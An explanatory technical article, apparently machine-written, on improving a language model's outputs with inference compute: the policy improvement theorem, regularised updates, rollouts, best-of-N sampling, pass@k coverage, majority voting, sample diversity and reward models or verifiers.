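# Using inference compute to improve a language model's policy: simulation, evaluation and planning

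## Policies, values and what counts as an improvement

Inference compute is the computation a language model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its first answer is one draw from those probabilities, and often not the best it could have given. With more computation, and no change to its weights, the same network can write several answers, predict what each would lead to, score them and keep the best, or it can plan a few steps ahead before committing to the first. Game-playing programs worked this way decades before language models existed, and most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a decision-maker can get more reward.

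That theory needs only a few terms. A *state* is the situation in which a choice falls due, an *action* is one of the choices open there, and a *reward* is a number that follows an action. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives each action $a$ in each state $s$ a probability $\pi(a|s)$. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward to expect from $s$ onwards if the policy makes every choice. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total to expect if the first action is $a$, whatever the policy would have preferred, and the policy makes every choice after that. So the value is the policy's own average of the action values:

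$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Suppose the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then $V$ is the probability that the model reaches a correct answer from a given partial solution, and $Q$ is that probability after the model adds a particular next line.

### A language model as a policy

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model's next-token probabilities are already a policy. This leaves open how much text to count as a single action.

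At the finest level of detail, an action is one token from a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 to 128,000. The state is the prompt plus everything written since. The current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, because the token is added to the end of the text. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses this setup, with a reward of zero at every token until the text ends.

Single tokens are hard to judge. *Stratagem* (2026) gives two reasons for preferring a larger unit: thousands of tokens share one reward at the end, and a meaningful piece of reasoning spans many tokens. If each action is a reasoning step, it is something like one line of a derivation, and the state is the derivation up to that line.

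The third grain, where an action is a complete command, matters for agents, which are models whose output runs commands or calls tools in some environment. The formal model in *CAPO* (2026) advances the environment once per complete action rather than once per token, because half a command has no effect on the environment. The agent doesn't choose what the environment returns, such as a file listing or an error message, so the next state may be uncertain. If the whole answer counts as one action, a single question reduces to one state, one choice and one reward, which *SeeUPO* (2026) identifies with the *contextual bandit* of the older literature.

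The same network serves at every grain, because the probability of a long action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes it:

$$\pi(a|s)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\pi(a_i\,|\,s,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}).$$

A command of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of only 0.12 as a whole, so two samples from the same model will often differ. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens. No procedure for improving on the model's first guess can compare them all, so in practice the model itself has to generate the few candidates to compare.

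### The policy improvement theorem

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines a *policy improvement operator* in the standard way, as a procedure that takes a policy and returns one with at least as high a value in every state and a higher value in at least one, unless the original policy was already optimal. A procedure that helps on most questions but hurts on a few does not meet this definition, even if it improves results greatly on average.

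Checking the definition directly would mean computing the new policy's value everywhere. The policy improvement theorem offers a shortcut that uses only the old policy's action values. Let $\pi'$ be the new policy. If, in every state,

$$\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\;\ge\;V^\pi(s),$$

then $V^{\pi'}(s)\ge V^\pi(s)$ in every state. In words: if it never hurts to let the new policy make one choice and then hand control back to the old one, it never hurts to let the new policy make all of them.

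The proof unrolls the condition one step at a time. Write $r_1, r_2,\dots$ for the rewards and $s_1, s_2,\dots$ for the states that follow $s$ under the new policy:

$$V^\pi(s)\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r_1+V^\pi(s_1)]\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r_1+r_2+V^\pi(s_2)]\le\dots\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r_1+\dots+r_T]=V^{\pi'}(s).$$

Each inequality applies the condition again at the next state. Once the inequalities reach the end of the task, the expression no longer involves the old policy.

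The most obvious way to meet the condition is to use the *greedy* policy, which always takes the action with the highest $Q$. The inequality holds because a maximum is never below an average.

All of this requires the exact $Q^\pi$, and nobody has that for a language model on a realistic task. The same unrolling shows how much an error can cost. If every estimate of $Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the greedy action can fall short of the best one by up to $2\varepsilon$. In the worst case that shortfall recurs at each step, so over $T$ steps the new policy may end up worse than the old one by as much as $2\varepsilon T$. For a task of five decisions and an error of 0.01 this is a loss of at most 0.1. For an answer of a thousand tokens, with a choice at each, the guarantee is empty. (That is a worst case, and real errors partly cancel. But it is a reason to be suspicious when someone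 invokes the theorem for a search that runs on estimated scores.)

### The regularised update

Being greedy stakes everything on the estimates. A gentler update keeps the old policy as a starting point and tilts it towards the better actions:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\eta\big).$$

The number $\eta$, often called a temperature, controls the strength of the tilt. The updated policy approaches the greedy choice as $\eta$ shrinks towards zero and the old policy as $\eta$ grows.

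Suppose a model solving an integral can start with substitution, integration by parts or a series expansion. Its prior, the probabilities it gives these moves before any search, is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The chances of finishing correctly after each move, which are the $Q$ values, are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. Under the prior, the overall chance of finishing correctly is therefore $0.6\times0.4+0.3\times0.7+0.1\times0.5=0.50$. With $\eta=0.2$, the three weights are $0.6e^{2}$, $0.3e^{3.5}$ and $0.1e^{2.5}$, or about 4.43, 9.93 and 1.22, and dividing each by their sum gives the new probabilities.

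| Policy for the opening move | Substitution | By parts | Series | Expected success | KL from prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Update, η = 1 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Update, η = 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Update, η = 0.05 | under 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 1.14 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.20 |

The last column is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

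$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the divergence over a whole answer equals the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, so a small shift at every token can add up to a large one over a long text.

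The exponential form is the distribution that maximises expected $Q$ minus $\eta$ times the KL divergence from the old policy. If $Z$ is the sum of the unnormalised weights, the objective for any distribution $p$ equals $\eta\log Z-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})$, which is largest when the second term is zero, at $p=\pi_{\text{new}}$. In the example with $\eta=0.2$, the update scores $0.60-0.2\times0.25=0.55$. The greedy choice scores only 0.46, less than the 0.50 for keeping the old policy, because its KL divergence from the old policy is much larger.

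With exact $Q$, the update satisfies the theorem. As $1/\eta$ rises from zero, expected $Q$ starts at $V^\pi$ and increases at a rate equal to the variance of $Q$ under the current distribution. Variance cannot be negative, so expected $Q$ never drops. Oren and colleagues add the condition that the old policy must give every action some probability. The update multiplies each action's probability by a factor, so it can make an unlikely answer more likely, but an answer with zero probability stays at zero. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) proves monotonic improvement for a procedure that alternates such KL-regularised steps.

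When action values are estimated, the prior limits the harm from overrating an action the model was unlikely to choose, but helps little if the model already favoured that action. Suppose a scorer rates the series expansion at 0.8 when its true value is 0.5. The greedy choice gains nothing over the prior, while the update with $\eta=0.2$ still reaches a true success rate of 0.58 because the prior gave the series expansion such a low probability. If the scorer instead rates substitution at 0.8 when its true value is 0.4, the greedy choice falls to 0.40 and the update to 0.47, both worse than not searching. Oren and colleagues address such errors by shrinking each action's estimated advantage ($Q$ minus $V$) towards zero in proportion to its uncertainty, which requires a reliable estimate of that uncertainty.

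### Rollouts in backgammon

The idea of improving a rough player by searching before each move goes back at least to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess. The closest version to what language models now do comes from backgammon. Galperin (1994) presented "rollouts" in a talk as a way to improve a policy during play, and *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) developed and tested the method.

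A *rollout* is one sequence of actions and outcomes starting from a given state. For each legal move, their program played the game to its end many times, using random dice and a fixed base policy to choose every later move for both sides. The average result estimates $Q^\pi$ for that move, and the program then played the move with the best average. This is the greedy policy of the theorem, with action values estimated by simulation. The method requires only the base policy's moves, so the policy's internal workings can be unknown.

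These simulations took a lot of computation. A typical position has about 20 legal moves, whose values often differ by only 0.01 points. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so telling such moves apart takes about 10,000 games per candidate. Tesauro and Galperin reduced the total to several tens of thousands of games by dropping candidates as soon as they looked hopeless, or too close to the best one for the choice to matter. Each game had 25 to 30 move decisions remaining, so choosing one improved move took about a million ordinary move decisions. They ran the games in parallel on IBM supercomputers.

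The gains from rollouts were also large. A simple network that played at a weak intermediate level lost 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon, a strong neural-network program playing without lookahead. With rollouts, the same network played TD-Gammon almost even, losing 0.01 points per game. On about 800 test positions, rollouts cut the average loss per move, measured against the best play, by a factor of 2.5 for a player that moved at random and by 3.2 to 3.9 for three simple networks.

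For stronger and slower networks, Tesauro and Galperin stopped each rollout after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's own estimate of the position reached, which introduced some bias but took far less computation. The most thorough settings cut the error by a factor of 4.8 for a small network and 6.6 for TD-Gammon. They distrusted the 6.6 because TD-Gammon had also generated the data used to grade the moves. Even without that result, better base players tended to improve by a larger factor. The size of the gains surprised them, since theory guarantees that an exact improvement step will help but doesn't predict by how much.

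Backgammon suits the method well because its rules give a perfect simulator, dice included, and its final score is indisputable. A language model choosing a command for a real computer, or a sentence for a real customer, may have neither. Rollouts do scale well with depth, however. For $B$ options and depth $D$, $N$ rollouts per option take about $N\times B\times D$ steps, whereas full-width search grows as $B^D$. Monte Carlo tree search, a later method, runs more of its simulations on branches that look promising.

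### What a candidate costs

The unit of inference compute for a language model is the generated token. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token takes about 2 FLOP (floating-point operations) per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) was an early user of this count. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those active weights count. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a typical case, with 31.7 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active. That model requires about 6.6 billion FLOP for one token, 6.6 trillion for a 1,000-token answer, and 106 trillion for sixteen such answers.

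Running eight rollouts for each of four candidate actions, at 2,000 tokens a rollout, takes 64,000 tokens, 32 times as many as continuing once without search. Scoring the rollouts takes further compute. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts the compute of its whole network on the text it reads, just as it does for a generator.

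The simple count needs two corrections. First, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) adds a term for attention, the operation by which each token draws on earlier ones. This term grows in proportion to the length of the text so far, so candidates late in a long agent session take more compute than candidates at the start. Second, generating texts in parallel saves time, because a chip generating one text spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and several texts can share each fetch. For one large open model on a rack of 72 chips, with prompts of 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI calculates that total output keeps rising until about 870 texts run at once. Generating sixteen answers in parallel therefore takes sixteen times the arithmetic of generating one but, on hardware with spare capacity, much less than sixteen times as long. The extra answers still use more electricity. *Energy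 Use of AI Inference* estimates that 15 times more tokens per query raises the median energy about 13-fold, from 0.34 to 4.32 watt-hours.

### One decision or all later ones

A rollout player improves its choice in the current state and then discards its estimates. The theorem covers this case because the new policy can differ from the old one in a single state, and the condition then holds with equality in every other state. Oren and colleagues extend the result to any limited set of states. They prove that finding the best improvement confined to such a set amounts to solving a smaller decision problem, in which the planner chooses freely inside the set and follows the old policy outside it. Planning several steps together can therefore beat choosing the best single action and then returning to the old policy, provided the model accurately predicts what follows.

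Search improves the language model's answer only to the current question. On the next question, the model starts from its first guess and must search again. Training instead changes the weights so that the better choice becomes the first guess. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. After training, each decision takes no more compute than the model's first guess did before. But all states share the same weights, so an update that raises the right answer to one question also shifts the answers to questions that were never searched, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that those answers won't get worse. Tesauro and Galperin proposed combining search and training in 1996, by training the base network on the values its own rollouts had found.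 Two decades later, the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its own search in much the same way.

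## Sampling several answers and keeping the best

The simplest search over a language model's answers is *best-of-N*, which goes only one action deep. The model writes N complete answers to the same question, a *scorer* rates each one, and the user gets the highest-rated answer. This requires no access to the model's weights. The scorer may be a program that runs tests, a learned model, or another language model acting as judge. For now, we assume that a higher score always means a better answer.

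If the whole answer counts as one action, a perfect score is the action value $Q$. The best of N draws is never worse than the first of them. Best-of-N therefore has an expected score at least as high as the model's own average, and the condition of the policy improvement theorem holds on every question. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves this and shows that the average over the worst outcomes improves too. (Developers also train models on the winning answers, so that a single sample later does about as well.)

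### What selection does to the distribution

Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one fresh sample scores no higher than answer $y$. An answer at the 90th percentile has $F=0.9$. The best of N independent samples scores no higher than $y$ only if all N do, which has probability $F(y)^N$. If scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, differentiating gives the new policy:

$$\pi_N(y)=N\,F(y)^{N-1}\,\pi(y).$$

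The very best answer becomes N times as likely as before. A median answer, with N = 16, becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The *win rate* is the chance that the selected answer beats one ordinary sample. Draw N answers for the selection and one more as the opponent. Each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the selected answer wins with probability $N/(N+1)$. For the KL divergence from the original policy, take the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_N/\pi$, which is $\log N+(N-1)\log F$. The winner's percentile has density $Nu^{N-1}$ between 0 and 1, and under that density the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$. The divergence is therefore

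$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi)=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

| N | Win rate against one sample | KL (nats) | Change in probability of a 90th-percentile answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | × 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | × 2.9 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | × 3.3 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 | × 0.08 |

Going from 4 samples to 16 adds 14 percentage points to the win rate, and going from 16 to 64 adds 4. By N = 64, selection is so strict that an answer at the 90th percentile is less likely to be returned than it would be without selection.

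For years papers quoted the KL expression as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it and the win-rate formula are upper bounds, accurate only while the samples rarely repeat. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large N gets, the divergence stays below $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, and the win rate stays below 0.75, because two good outputs tie. Similar limits apply whenever the scorer only marks answers right or wrong. If a quarter of the model's answers are right, best-of-N can at most restrict the model to that quarter, a divergence of $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats.

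### Best-of-N and the exponential tilt

The regularised update, or *exponential tilt*, is the policy proportional to $\pi(y)\exp(r(y)/\lambda)$, where $r$ is the score and $\lambda$ is the temperature. No policy with the same KL divergence from $\pi$ has a higher expected score. Best-of-N differs from the tilt because it uses only the ranking of the answers, not how much better the winner is.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) has an example where this matters. A model gives three answers with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and their scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Only the rarest answer is worth much. Working the example through for N = 4, and choosing the tilt that moves equally far from the original, gives these figures:

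| Policy | Common answer | Middling answer | Rare answer | Expected score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.316 | 0.498 | 0.186 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Tilt | 0.466 | 0.193 | 0.340 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Best-of-4 returns the middling answer half the time. That answer ranks above the common one but is hardly more useful. In this example, best-of-N stays clearly below the optimum until N is about 50.

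The gap is often much smaller. Beirami and colleagues compared the two policies by win rate, which depends only on ranks, and found them nearly equal on a different three-answer model. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that under strong assumptions best-of-N is approximately an exponential tilt whose strength grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{\log N}$.

*Soft best-of-N* comes closer to the tilt without requiring the model's probabilities. It draws N answers as before, then picks one at random with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as $\lambda$ grows it becomes a single ordinary sample. For a fixed $\lambda$ and scores between 0 and 1, the divergence between the exact tilt and soft best-of-N is at most

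$$\frac{1}{N}\sinh^2\!\Big(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big).$$

With $\lambda=1$, three samples are enough to bring this below 0.1 nats. With $\lambda=0.2$, a much stronger tilt, the guarantee takes about 370.

If the scorer is perfect and only the score matters, there is no reason to soften the selection, because the best of the N samples always scores at least as high as any other choice among them. Softening helps when staying close to the original policy has value of its own, or when the scores are unreliable. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) report in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that softening reduces over-optimisation, the loss of true quality from selecting too strongly on a flawed score.

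### Coverage and pass@k

For a maths problem or a bug fix, the score is usually just right or wrong. Best-of-N with a perfect scorer then succeeds whenever at least one sample is right. The probability of this for $k$ samples is *pass@k*. If each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each sample has a $p=1\%$ chance of being correct, 100 samples contain a correct answer 63% of the time, and 300 samples do 95% of the time. *Coverage* is the probability that at least one sample is correct, averaged over a set of problems, or the fraction of those problems that at least one sample solves.

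To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw a larger number of samples, $n$, and count the correct ones, $c$. They then compute the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that would have contained at least one correct answer:

$$\text{pass@}k\approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

This uses every sample and is right on average, unlike putting the estimate $c/n$ into the first formula.

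*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure coverage systematically with up to 10,000 samples per problem. The models are now old, but the curves are still the standard reference. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from GitHub, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which had seen little code in training, solved none of those problems at any number of samples tested, since sampling only finds answers to which the policy already gives some probability.

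Repeated sampling could also save money. At 2024 prices, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite bugs for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

These figures assume that something picks out the correct sample. On SWE-bench Lite, the benchmark's own tests did this, but an engineer with a new bug may have no such tests. The tests gave inconsistent results on identical code for 11.3% of the problems, though excluding those problems changed little. For maths problems, coverage counts a sample as correct if its final number matches the answer key, so a lucky guess would count. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to grade-school problems and found over 90% of them sound, including most of those on problems the model rarely solved.

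### Problems of unequal difficulty

For a single problem, the chance that all $k$ samples fail shrinks by a constant factor with each new sample. The average failure rate over a benchmark falls much more slowly, because the easy problems are soon solved and most of the remaining failures are on hard ones.

If a single sample succeeds 10% of the time on average across a benchmark, the coverage from 20 samples depends on how difficulty varies between problems. If every problem has $p=0.10$, 20 samples cover 88% of them. If half the problems have $p=0.19$ and half have $p=0.01$, the single-sample average is the same, but 20 samples cover 99% of the first half and 18% of the second, or 58% overall. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that any spread in difficulty keeps coverage below what the average $p$ would suggest.

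The climb is slower when more of the problems are very hard. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after $k$ samples is exactly $1/(k+1)$, so each halving takes about twice as many samples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, the average failure rate falls as $k^{-b}$ if the density of problems near $p=0$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ and, under mild conditions, only if it does. With $b=0.3$, each halving takes about ten times as many samples. Using data from *Large Language Monkeys* on 128 maths problems, Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the failure rate falls exponentially on each problem while the average follows a power law.

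*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that at large $k$, knowing whether an easy problem has $p=0.25$ or $p=0.75$ barely helps to forecast pass@$k$, and recommends using the measurement budget on the hardest problems.

The same arithmetic suggests how to divide samples among problems when the aim is to solve them. After $k$ samples, one more raises the chance of success by $p(1-p)^k$, as *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) notes. With ten samples taken, the eleventh adds 0.05 percentage points on a problem with $p=0.5$, 3.5 points at $p=0.1$ and 0.1 points at $p=0.001$. Extra samples should therefore go to problems that are hard but within reach, rather than being shared equally.

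Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so adaptive methods have to infer it from the samples. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) treats disagreement among a question's answers as a sign of difficulty, and gives questions with more disagreement a larger share of a fixed total budget. This raised average accuracy by up to 2.3% compared with splitting the budget equally, a modest but useful gain.

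*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats sampling as a problem of deciding when to stop. If each sample carries a fixed penalty, the best rule is to keep sampling until an answer reaches the score at which the expected improvement from one more sample equals that penalty. The method estimates this threshold as scores come in, and deliberately sets it slightly high to avoid stopping too soon. On two sets of chat prompts, it matched the reward-model score of ordinary best-of-N with 15–35% fewer answers.

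### Majority voting

Many questions have a short final answer but no scorer. For these, *majority voting*, also called self-consistency, samples N answers and returns the most common one, even if it gets less than half the votes.

Majority voting can raise average accuracy a good deal, but it isn't a policy improvement operator in the strict sense, because it can lower accuracy on some questions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. If its mistakes are scattered over dozens of different wrong answers, the right answer is the most common, and with enough samples the vote is almost always correct. But if one particular mistake turns up 40% of the time, the vote is almost always wrong with enough samples.

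Bay and Yearick measured both effects using 256 samples from a small 2024 model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on each of 500 competition maths problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45%, with nearly all of the gain coming within the first 64 samples. About half of that 45% came from problems the model solved less than half the time, where its wrong answers were spread across different values. Coverage reached 88%, so on more than 40% of the problems at least one sample was correct but voting selected a wrong answer.

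The gap widens with more samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, increasing the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition maths from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the best accuracy from voting or a learned reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A correct answer that appears three times in 10,000 samples can't win a vote. Without a scorer, a few dozen samples give most of the possible improvement, and thousands mainly help on tasks with a reliable check.

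### When the samples are too alike

Samples drawn with the same prompt and settings are statistically independent, but they may still all use the same approach if the policy puts nearly all its probability on it. If that approach is wrong, another hundred samples will mostly repeat it.

Burton (2026) measured this in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*. The model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL from 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the scorer is practically perfect. Of 244 theorems, the model proved 38 with 16 samples, 42 with 32, and still 42 with 64. For about half the theorems, all the sampled proofs opened with the same command. Burton then varied how the samples started by working through a fixed list of 15 openings, one of them blank, and adding short hints once the list ran out. With this change, the model proved 55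 theorems with 16 samples, 58 with 32, and 60 with 64.

Varying the prompt alone did not help. With 16 samples, rewording the instructions left the total at 38, and inserting meaningless comments cut it to 25. The openings also did not help every model. One stronger prover went from 126 theorems to 127, and another proved ten fewer on average over three runs. Burton suggests that the second prover already tried a wide range of openings, but concedes that the stronger provers may have had less to gain. He also notes that newer Lean systems, which show the model its errors and let it repair the proof, already avoid much of the problem.

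Training strongly affects how similar the samples are. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) drew eight answers to each of 100 maths problems and found that 58% were duplicates when the base model sampled at a low temperature, compared with 83% after reinforcement learning. Some of this increase is harmless, because a model that is right more often also repeats itself more often. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that fine-tuning on varied solutions still left a model with only a few ways of reasoning, unless the training data showed several ways of solving the *same* problem.

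PlanSearch, a 2024 method for programming problems, samples plans before it samples programs. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*. The method came from an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini wrote five solution ideas for each of 75 problems and then 25 programs from each idea. For most ideas, either nearly all the programs passed or nearly all failed. Sampling more programs from the same idea added little, so they looked for variety among the ideas instead.

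PlanSearch first asks the model for three to six observations about the problem, such as "use binary search". It then forms every combination of at most two observations and asks the model for new ones that build on each combination. The model writes a plan in plain English from each resulting set. PlanSearch then tells the model that the plan is wrong and asks for a second one. The model turns both plans into pseudocode and then into Python. Many of the observations are false, but this does no harm as long as some combination leads to a program that passes the tests.

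The results below are percentages of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. They cover only problems from May to September 2024, so that the models could not have seen them in training.

| Model | One sample | 200 ordinary samples | 200 samples with PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 73.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 77.0 |
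| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, planning first more than doubled the gain from 200 samples. The method uses more tokens per program, but Wang and colleagues report that it still beats ordinary sampling at equal compute once the budget is large enough. It often lowers the success rate of a single sample, because it shifts probability from the model's most likely idea to others. It barely helped o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, because o1-mini already solved nine problems in ten with 200 ordinary samples. Nearly all of today's models also reason at length, so they may not show the gains reported in 2024.

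Variety alone doesn't raise coverage either. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) used grade-school maths problems to test a method that selects ten varied chains of reasoning from a larger pool. The ten were far more varied than ordinary samples, but included a correct answer 91.5% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best setting of ordinary sampling.

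## Scoring candidates, and what errors in the scores do

So far we have assumed that a higher score always means a better answer, but few real scorers are that accurate. Their errors matter more as the number of candidates grows, because selection picks the highest-scoring answer even when its score is too high.

### Kinds of scorer

The most reliable scorers are programs, such as the Lean proof checker or a script that compares answers with a key. Unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, are less reliable because they cover only those inputs. For example, a sorting function that returns its input unchanged passes any test whose list is already in order.

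Most tasks have no such program, so developers train a model to do the scoring. An *outcome reward model* reads the question and the complete answer and outputs one number. Its training data may be answers with a mark for right or wrong, which the model learns to predict. For open-ended tasks such as chat, the data are usually pairs of answers in which a person or a stronger model has picked the better one. Training then assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

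$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Adding 100 to every answer's score changes none of these probabilities. Such a model can therefore rank candidates, but you can't tell from its scores whether even the best candidate is any good.

A *process reward model* scores unfinished answers, usually one step at a time. Some versions predict whether a human marker would call the latest step valid. Others estimate the value $V$ of the text so far. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, describe the usual recipe for value models. Developers take many partial answers, let the language model finish each one, and fit $\hat V$ to the final scores by least squares:

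$$\hat V=\arg\min_{V}\sum\big(V(\text{partial answer})-\text{final score}\big)^2.$$

The prediction that minimises squared error is the average, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model $\hat V$ would equal the true value. In practice the data are thin. If three of eight continuations succeed, the estimate of 0.375 has a standard error of 0.17. (The two kinds of step score can also disagree, because a valid step may lead nowhere and a model may recover from an invalid one.)

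The remaining option is to ask a general-purpose language model whether the candidate is correct. Such a *judge* needs no training and can rate almost anything. But a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict may use about as many tokens as the answer itself, so judging every candidate once roughly halves the number of candidates that fit in a fixed compute budget.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

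Many solutions are quicker to check than to find. A Hamiltonian cycle, for example, is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Among 20 points there are about $6\times10^{16}$ possible round trips, but checking a proposed one takes 20 look-ups. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the same argument about chains of deductions. A checker can go through a proposed chain one step at a time, whereas the writer has to find a sequence of steps that is valid from start to finish.

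A model can also learn to verify answers without learning to generate them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies language models that score an answer by how much their own probability for it has risen or fallen relative to a reference model's. It proves that such a model can become a correct verifier while its chance of generating a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor, so a model that was very unlikely to generate one remains so.

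Some gaps between checking and producing are unrelated to search. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational gaps, like the one above, from factual and aesthetic ones. A factual gap is, for example, the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. An aesthetic gap, such as the one between writing great prose and recognising it, is much harder to measure.

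To trace the factual gap, they taught eight small open models 150 invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to produce the facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly. After learning a new version of a fact, the models gave only the new answer when asked for it but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check them, so a judge with this flaw will pass outdated answers.

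Models don't always check facts better than they produce them. Davidson and colleagues tested models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When the web had little about an event, as with most lottery draws, the models could neither produce nor confirm the fact. As coverage increased, checking improved first, and producing caught up once coverage was plentiful. So having a model judge its own factual answers helps mainly on facts with moderate web coverage.

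Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, the most thorough measurement of verification for reasoning. They measured *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because if a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is 90% accurate but has a gain of zero.

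Self-checking gave little gain on any task. Checking answers from other models in the same family helped somewhat more, and checking answers from a different family helped most. Stronger solvers did not gain more from self-checking, and were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. Gains were highest on mathematical and logical tasks, as expected from the argument about search.

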